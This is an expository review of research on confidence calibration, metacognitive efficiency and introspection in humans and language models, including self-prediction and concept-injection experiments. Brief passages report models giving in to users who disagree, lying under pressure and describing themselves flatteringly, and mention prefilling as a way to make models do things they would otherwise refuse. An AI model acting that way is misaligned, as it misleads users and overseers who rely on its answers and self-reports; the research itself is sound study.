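A statement of confidence, such as "I'm 70% sure", summarizes in one number everything the speaker can draw on: how clearly she remembers the answer, how well it fits with other things she knows, and how often she has been wrong about similar questions. Very different states of mind can lead to the same 70%, so most of this information is lost. But confidence is easier to check than the reasons someone gives for a choice, because anyone who knows the right answers can compare them with a long record of such numbers.

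### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three people each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Anna reports 70% confidence every time. Ben reports 90% for 60 of his answers, 54 of them right, and 40% for the other 40, 16 of them right. Carla reports 100% whenever she is right and 99% whenever she is wrong, an extreme pattern taken from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026).

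| Person | Calibration error | AUROC | Mistakes found by checking the 40 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.50 | 12 of 30, on average |
| Ben | 0 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 |
| Carla | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Anna's number doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

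Discrimination can also be measured in bits. With 70 right answers out of 100, the uncertainty about whether any one answer is right is 0.88 bits. Ben's confidence removes 0.21 bits of it, or 24%, while Anna's removes none and Carla's removes all of it. Peter Dayan proposed measures of this kind in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. Carla's reports are biased but not lossy, so a listener who knows her habits can tell exactly which answers are right, but one who doesn't will trust all her mistakes.

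### How much of the evidence reaches the rating

Good discrimination isn't always a sign of good self-knowledge, because mistakes are easier to recognise when the task itself is easy. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Suppose a person has to say whether a faint cloud of dots is drifting up or down. The theory assumes that each look gives her a certain amount of evidence, which varies randomly around one average when the dots drift up and a lower average when they drift down. She says "up" whenever the evidence is above some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

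*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is how often she says "up" when the dots drift up, *F* is how often she says "up" when they drift down, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, the positions are 1 and −1, and *d*′ is 2.

Evidence far from the cut-off should make her more confident than evidence close to it. Her *d*′ therefore limits how well her confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an observer who used all the available evidence would need to produce her confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ gives her metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means she used all her evidence in her ratings, and a lower ratio means some of it was lost.

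In a constructed example, three people rate each answer as either confident or unsure.

| Person | *d*′ | Right answers overall | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Meta-*d*′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| Emil | 2 | 84% | 59% | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Farah | 1 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 1 | 1 |

Dana and Emil see the dots equally well, but Emil is confident about too many of his mistakes. An ideal observer with ratings like his would be right only 69% of the time. Farah really is right only 69% of the time, so her ratings are as good as her eyesight allows. Emil and Farah would have the same AUROC, although only Emil's ratings lose information from what he saw.

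In most experiments, people's average ratio is somewhat below 1. It can exceed 1, for instance if someone keeps gathering evidence after answering. Estimating the ratio for an individual takes a lot of data. *Measuring metacognitive performance* used the Confidence Database, a public collection that held 145 studies at the time, and generally included only people who completed at least 400 trials and had a *d*′ above 0.5. This reduced the sample from 6,912 people to 1,757. Even with enough trials, the ratio still depends somewhat on how well people do at the task, so it doesn't fully separate self-knowledge from skill.

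Confidence is distorted partly because people give too much weight to evidence for the option they chose and too little to evidence against it. In 2015 Ai Koizumi, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau strengthened the evidence for both options in a visual task. Accuracy stayed the same, but people became more confident. Their confidence seems to have followed the amount of evidence for their answer, when it should have followed the difference in evidence between the two options.

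### Acting on confidence

People use their confidence even when it is misleading. In a 2018 experiment by Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung, people judged colours in two conditions. They were equally accurate in both but felt less sure in one, and in that one they asked for more information more often. Their confidence, rather than their actual chance of being wrong, best explains the difference. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which people with low confidence were more likely to change their minds, and in which animals seem to have used confidence to decide whether to take or skip a test.

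How people act on their confidence may be more informative than how they report it. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* compared two versions of a memory task for sounds, one in which people bet on their memory and one in which they rated it directly. Their metacognitive efficiency was higher when they bet.

### Probabilities and statements in language models

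A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore measure its confidence without asking, by looking up the probability of the answer it gave. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that these probabilities were well calibrated for large models answering multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The predictions were fairly good, but less well calibrated on new kinds of questions.

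Most users never see token probabilities, only the confidence that the model states in words, which is usually too high. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of five. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. These models' reports are as uninformative as Anna's and also badly calibrated. This may be partly due to how developers grade models. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model never loses points by guessing.

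A model may have better information than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information was almost unrelated to the pattern of activations behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that their stated confidence matched this internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. Plunkett and colleagues' models likewise reported their preferences more accurately after training to do so.

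Larger models do better on simple tasks. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Their metacognitive efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For a given model, the AUROC rose and fell across tasks largely with *d*′, as the example of Emil and Farah would suggest. In one comparison between Mistral and DeepSeek on different tasks, Mistral had the higher efficiency but DeepSeek had the higher AUROC.

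Meta-*d*′ does not suit open questions, which have no fixed pair of possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore used the information measure from the Anna, Ben and Carla example, with token probabilities as confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the confidence of four small models supplied 15% to 30% of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was least informative in the most accurate model and most informative in the least accurate one.

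An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported a perfect inverse relation between models' accuracy and how informative their confidence was. But the automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. With corrected marks, the relation weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second set. Four models are too few to establish such a relation anyway, and this case shows that marking errors can easily be mistaken for differences in self-knowledge.

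It is hard to say whether stated confidence or token probability is better, because the result depends on how researchers measure the probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its probability.

| Measure of confidence | Average AUROC |
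|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |

After the bare question, the average probability of an answer was 0.15, far below the models' usual accuracy. A low probability may just mean that the model would have worded its answer differently. After the original prompt, the average was 0.73, too high for every model on every set of questions. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated. A claim that a model's words are more or less reliable than its probabilities therefore means little without the exact prompt.

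### Answering or delegating

A model asked for its confidence may also imitate how people talk about confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), avoids this problem by not asking models to report their confidence. Ackerman borrowed the approach from experiments in which animals can skip a test they are likely to fail.

Ackerman first had each of 17 models answer difficult questions alone, to establish which ones it could answer. The questions were about science or obscure facts, and each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In the Delegate Game that followed, the model saw a record of how a fictional teammate had done on 50 other questions. It could then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. A model that knows which questions it can answer should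 keep those and pass on the rest.

But a model could also pass on any question that looks hard. To rule this out, Ackerman controlled for topic, answer type, human ratings of difficulty, question length and the share of non-letter characters. For models whose token probabilities were available, he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these controls, many models still tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong, but the effect was small. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, which means the model's earlier success explained only about 9% of the remaining variation in its decisions. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 with a second measure, the spread of the model's earlier probabilities over the possible answers, which is wide when the model is unsure. This is probably the fairer test, because a model that acts sensibly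 on its uncertainty can still be wrong about an answer it gave a high probability.

Surface features often influenced the models at least as much as their own uncertainty did. Some of this influence was harmful. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, even though they did better than average on them. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, while *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. A model with a good sense of its own abilities can still do badly if it sets its threshold for delegating too high or too low. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

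Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Their statements followed surface features more closely than their decisions in the game did, and mostly followed their earlier uncertainty less closely. As with the people who placed bets, behaviour revealed more than direct report. But the game may not require self-assessment, because a model could start to form an answer that competes directly with the option to delegate. In a stricter version, some of the models that had done well had to decide whether to delegate before they were allowed to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

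The newest models in these experiments date from August 2025. Newer models tended to do better than older ones, so current models may well score higher.

### Changing the confidence signal

Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly whether an internal signal drives such decisions. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it skipped more than half the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted when it would abstain, and so did the confidence it had stated in words.

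The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and in all four models each helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma 3 27B, the activations just before the answer contained nearly all the information that either measure added to this prediction. Kumaran and colleagues call both measures lossy readouts of a richer internal state. But even that state predicted poorly whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59, so the measures were not leaving out accurate information about the models' mistakes.

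The researchers then changed Gemma's activations while it considered new questions. They added or subtracted the average difference in activations between trials on which it strongly preferred an answer and trials on which it was close to abstaining. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the activations cause the decision, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence, because the researchers chose them partly by how close Gemma had been to abstaining. They might instead represent a general reluctance to answer.

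Models also follow instructions about confidence only loosely. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a certain threshold, it abstained more as they raised the threshold. But according to their fitted formula, with a threshold of 46%, it would abstain half the time even when its confidence was 80%. A user who sets a threshold therefore has to test how the model applies it.

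### What one number leaves out

Two doctors are each 60% sure of a diagnosis. One hasn't yet ordered a blood test that would settle the matter. The other has all the results, and they are inconclusive. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the agent that may abstain, that a right diagnosis gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and no diagnosis gains nothing. Committing to a diagnosis now would lose an average of 0.6 points, so both doctors should hold off. If ordering a blood test takes away 0.2 points, the first doctor can order one, make the right diagnosis, and end up with 0.8. The second doctor would lose 0.2 points and learn nothing, so only the first should order a test, even though both report the same confidence.

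A third doctor might say "60%" because she has never seen a case like this and is guessing. Even an excellent record with familiar diseases is little guide to how far to trust her here. Calibration always describes a person or system on a particular range of questions. Cacioli found that all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions, so an average over all topics would have made their confidence on those questions look more informative than it was. "I have never seen this before" is more useful to the third doctor's patient than any percentage, because it is a reason to find a specialist.

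When the stakes are fixed, the questions are familiar and nobody can get more information, a calibrated number is enough to decide whether to answer or abstain. In most other cases the reason for the doubt matters too. Servajean and Servajean suggest that AI systems working with people should ideally explain where their uncertainty comes from, so that people can see whether it can be reduced and how. But such an explanation would be an introspective report of the less reliable kind, and much harder to check than a number.

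### Doubt about the question or about oneself

A low confidence rating may be a judgement about the question rather than about the system answering it. Anyone can see that "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is harder than "What is the capital of France?" A model trained on a lot of human writing could rate its confidence this way without using any information about its own state. Its ratings could even be well calibrated, if the questions that people find hard are also hard for the model.

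Ackerman's controls address this objection, but they can't cover every surface feature. Another approach is to keep the question the same and vary the order of its options. Kumaran and colleagues did this 20 times per question with GPT-4o, and measured each question's difficulty for the model by the share of right answers. GPT-4o's confidence on a given trial predicted abstention much better than this measure did, and the measure added almost nothing once they accounted for confidence. The model's confidence therefore reflected more than the question's average difficulty.

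Kim and Kang inserted either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one after the same question and had the model state how likely that answer was to be right. The stated confidence was nearly the same for both, which could mean that the models were mainly rating the question, or that they didn't know the answer and found both plausible. The models also tended to favour their own wrong answers over other wrong answers, which a judgement about the question alone cannot explain. These were mostly small models, and larger ones may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

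Someone who only wants to know which answers to check can use either kind of judgement. The difference matters when a model's abilities don't match how hard a question looks, for example after its developers have trained it on an obscure subject. Confidence based on how hard the question looks would then stay too low. Researchers could test for this by teaching a model the answers to half of a set of equally obscure questions and checking whether its confidence rises only for that half. They can also ask a second model to predict, from the questions alone, which ones the first will get right. If the second model does as well as the first, the first model's confidence is no evidence of privileged access.

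## Language models that predict their own behaviour

Researchers can test a language model's self-knowledge by comparing how well it and a second model predict its answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same record of that behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. Other researchers have since questioned that conclusion, partly because they disagree about what would count as introspection in a language model.

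### The second character of an answer

In a typical question, the model had to say what the second character of its output would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". In other questions, it had to predict whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation to see what it did.

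Binder and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict their own behaviour, using 30,000 examples of that behaviour, and tested them on new kinds of prompts. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama 70B, a model from Meta, from examples of its behaviour, and Llama was trained to predict GPT-4o in the same way. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More examples didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped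 improving after about 10,000. For the older GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but the models' predictions also came to reflect how likely their other answers were. In one task, the average gap between Llama's predictions and the actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. When GPT-4o and Llama were trained on each other's answers instead, the gap hardly changed.

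In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had at least partly followed the change. This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, though the extra training could have shifted the answers and the predictions separately.

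Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A language model processes text in successive layers, so the earlier layers could work out the answer "Fuji" and the later ones could pick out its second letter. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. Writing a story takes hundreds of steps, each depending on the words so far, and the model had to predict the result without taking them. There may be no shortcut, as with the programs whose results can be found only by running them. The 2024 version of *Looking Inward* also reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers.

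If this explanation is right, the models predict their behaviour by running part of the original process, not by using a separate description of their habits, and they lose whatever doesn't fit into a single pass. By contrast, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips argued that people who pretend not to know an answer rely on a simplified model.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Binder and colleagues gave Llama and GPT-4o equivalent training examples, but they did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o may therefore have predicted Llama badly just because it is a different kind of model. Another model that closely resembled Llama could predict Llama by simulating itself.

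Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did control for this. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning. The inner state they studied was the probability a model gives to a sentence. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one detail of grammar and calculated how much more probability the model gave one than the other. Then they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly its answer favoured one of them. They compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical, differing only in their random initial weights.

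The models judged grammar well, but their judgements correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above .25. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, in which the models judged which of two words should come next, gave the same result. It included random strings of words, which have no correct next word that could lead all the models to agree.

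These findings don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. The low correlations also make any advantage hard to detect. But the objection about similarity still applies to the original experiment, and the obvious way to answer it would be to train a nearly identical model as the outsider. The objection also applies to some later positive evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger, but those models came from different families.

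In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey thinks that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Three definitions of introspection

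In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an inner state that helped cause the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem and describe its process, its account included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, so it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

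Under a lightweight definition of introspection, a model's accurate report about itself counts as introspective if the state it describes helped cause the report. One such state is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Gemini has no direct access to this setting, but it sometimes identified a low temperature from the predictable style of its own replies. Those reports meet the definition because the temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the report.

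Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025; presented at ICML 2026) that an accurate self-report isn't necessarily introspective, since someone can correctly report a fever by reading a thermometer. For a report to count as introspection, they require the process behind it to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, though it needn't be perfect.

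One study repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

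The first result shows that the wording of a request can easily distort these reports. The second is weaker evidence against privileged access, because no model did better than chance. Temperature is also an unfavourable test, since it acts only at the end of the model's computation, when it picks a word, so a model could have good access to its earlier processing and still fail.

Belinda Li of MIT, in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), asks for "privileged, causal self-consistency". A model's account of itself must be accurate, and more accurate than an account from another model with the same resources and access to the same inputs and outputs. The account and the behaviour must also change together, in both directions. Suppose a medical model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests. If training removes this habit, the model's description of itself should change. If training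 instead teaches it to say that it ignores such suggestions, it should start to ignore them. Requiring behaviour to follow the description is more a goal for designing models than a test of self-knowledge, since a person who knows she is impatient would not become patient by learning to say that she is patient.

All three definitions leave room for a coarse self-model. Suppose a model can report only that it gives in to users "often" or "rarely" on a given subject, and is right about eight subjects out of ten. For Comșa and Shanahan, the eight correct reports are introspective if the tendency to give in helped to cause them. For Song, Lederman and colleagues, they count only if an outsider using the same amount of computation would be less accurate. Li would also want the reports to follow changes in the tendency. If training reduced how often the model gives in from 90% to 70% and it still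 reported "often", the report would be accurate but would have missed the change. Li concedes that perhaps no model can meet this causal requirement for every possible change.

Taken literally, the definition of Song, Lederman and colleagues also seems to exclude the self-predictions in *Looking Inward*, although they cite that paper as evidence of privileged access. Anyone who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and read the second character of its answer. This takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more accurate. Self-prediction would save effort mainly on long tasks, where Binder and colleagues' models failed at it.

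### From single answers to tendencies

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. But in a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. If so, GPT-5.2 may simply have given a better immediate answer, without drawing on any knowledge of itself.

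Across the whole set of tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, even without fine-tuning. However, the comparison used an average of other models and did not control for similarity between models.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied general tendencies, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, or lies under pressure. They ran nine sets of tests on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and measured how well different predictions matched the models' behaviour.

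| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | .35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | .53 |

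The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, although asking them about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user who disagreed, whatever the subject. Because this prediction is the same for every subject, correcting it for bias wouldn't show which subjects are risky.

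A model also had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour when it was given a record of its past behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of .19 with its behaviour, compared with .28 for a separate model that read the same record.

The models found the same subjects hard, so each had almost nothing distinctive to know about its own abilities. They differed a great deal in how they followed rules during longer tasks, so self-knowledge could have mattered there. But in those tasks they had to predict their behaviour from the opening situation alone, which anyone might find difficult for a long interaction.

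Blandfort and Pawar's results are compatible with self-simulation. A model that can work out one short answer in advance can't necessarily predict how often it will give in over hundreds of conversations. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how it had behaved before.

### Looking for a shared cause

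The comparison with an outsider doesn't establish whether a report is grounded, and Plunkett and colleagues' study of hidden preferences left this question open. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to answer it by examining a model's internals.

Researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 characters with random preferences, but never trained it to report those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated well with the intended preferences (.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with the preferences its choices revealed (about .25). Later in training, these correlations rose to .92 and .83, so the model learned to make the choices long before it could accurately report the preferences behind them.

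Atkinson and colleagues found that the later version depended on preference information stored five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. Results from a smaller model support this idea: it reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. A model may therefore fail to report a preference that guides its choices because the information is in the wrong layers.

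Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models by adding a small trainable component, called an adapter, to the early and late versions. Both models in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character and chose equally well, but only the one based on the late version reported those preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaged .34 for the models that reported accurately and .08 for those that did not.

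These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the adapters directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's full effect. This is good evidence that these models' choices and reports relied partly on the same stored information.

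The method doesn't require anyone to check or even understand the reports, which would be valuable when nobody knows the right answer. But the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. All the accurate reporters also came from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some other difference between the versions could have contributed to the result. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

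### What a report is worth without privileged access

A self-report can be useful even if an outsider could have produced it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. When the researchers renamed these "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting this in new cases, including prompts from a different source.

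Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that these models introspect. The training may have taught the models what tends to mislead language models in general. A correct prediction can still help a user understand why an answer went wrong, although running the changed prompt is more reliable.

A model's report about its own behaviour adds nothing if an outsider has already made the same prediction from the same information. It can still add something when the outsider is equally accurate, because the two may make different mistakes. Suppose a model and an outsider each answer yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour and are each right 80% of the time. If they get the same questions wrong, asking both is no better than asking one. If their errors are independent and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, they agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those. Researchers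 who want to know what a self-report adds should therefore test whether it improves the outsider's prediction, as well as which of the two is more accurate.

Blandfort and Pawar's findings suggest that the better way to get a model's general knowledge about AI behaviour is to ask it about AI agents in general rather than about itself, because the answers are at least as informative and less flattering. But this knowledge is least useful when training has given the model an unusual habit. The model's description of a typical assistant and the prediction of an outsider who knows only typical models would then both leave out the habit, so their agreement would be no reason to trust either.

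## Language models asked whether their activations were changed

Researchers can change a model's inner state to test directly whether its reports about that state are grounded in it. They add a pattern to the model's activations, leave the text it reads unchanged, and ask whether it detects anything. Some models detect the change too often for chance to explain, but they miss many changes and often can't identify the ones they detect.

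### Adding a concept

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, extracted such patterns by giving a model prompts like "Tell me about bread" and recording its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted its average activations for many other words, which left the pattern distinctive to bread.

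Suppose the lists had only three numbers. If the activations for "bread" are (2, 5, 1) and the average for other words is (2, 1, 1), the pattern for bread is (0, 4, 0). In some later conversation that has nothing to do with bread, the activations at the same layer are (3, 0, 2). Adding the pattern at strength 2 changes them to (3, 8, 2). In symbols,

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the pattern and *α* for the strength. Lindsey calls this concept injection.

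In the main test, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected one, and if so what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model replied.

### Four criteria and a 20% success rate

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

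- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its state before reporting it, and doesn't merely turn the state into a word.

The third criterion serves much the same purpose as requiring privileged access. A model that has just written three sentences about the sea could infer from them that someone had injected "ocean", but so could any other reader.

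The fourth, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If researchers inject "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because the injection made that word more likely. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because nothing in the pattern for "love" would naturally lead to the answer "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is still only indirect evidence.

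Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers at the best strength. To pass, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Opus 4.1 and the similar Opus 4 did best of the models Lindsey tested. Both date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, so 20% is not an estimate for current ones.

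The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually did not detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At strengths in between, the model sometimes denied detecting anything even though the injected concept appeared in its reply. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

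Even a successful reply can include made-up details. The experiment verifies only that the model noticed something and named the right concept. The model often also described how the thought felt, for instance as unnaturally intense, and the experiment can't check those descriptions.

### A word the model did not choose

A second experiment tested whether a model uses information about its earlier states without being asked to introspect. Users of some systems can write part of a model's reply, which developers call prefilling. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually answered that the word was an accident.

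Injecting "bread" while the model read the original sentence, before the prefilled word, made the model accept the word as its own more often. Injecting some other word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on what it was about to say at the time, as well as on the text. This self-knowledge is useful because people prefill replies to get models to do things they would otherwise refuse.

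Once misled, the model also invented reasons for having thought of bread, much as people defend a choice they did not make. The experiment worked best with injections slightly more than halfway through the layers. Injections at the best layer for the first test had no effect here, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

### Noticing without naming

Lindsey's 20% combines noticing a change with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies at the best layer, but named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer.

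"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's specific wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses had no clear connection to the injected concepts. They tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, which suggests that the models detected something unusual and then produced a default answer.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Lederman and Mahowald placed the concept word in the conversation before asking the question. At the layers where this helped most, Qwen named the concept correctly 18 percentage points more often and noticed a change 11 points more often. In the other, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it through the reply, and correct naming fell sharply. They conclude that the models detect a change but not its content, and that a model names the concept correctly because the injection makes it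 more likely to talk about that concept.

This doesn't seem to be true of every model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, fits the pattern well. It reported 61% of the injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts. It named 8.7% when the researchers injected a concept and asked only for the first word that came to mind.

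Google's Gemma-3-27B detected 45% of the injections. It named the exact word 31% of the time when asked about injected thoughts, compared with 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. The injection's direct effect on word choice was the same in both cases, so the question about thoughts must have given the model access to something beyond that effect.

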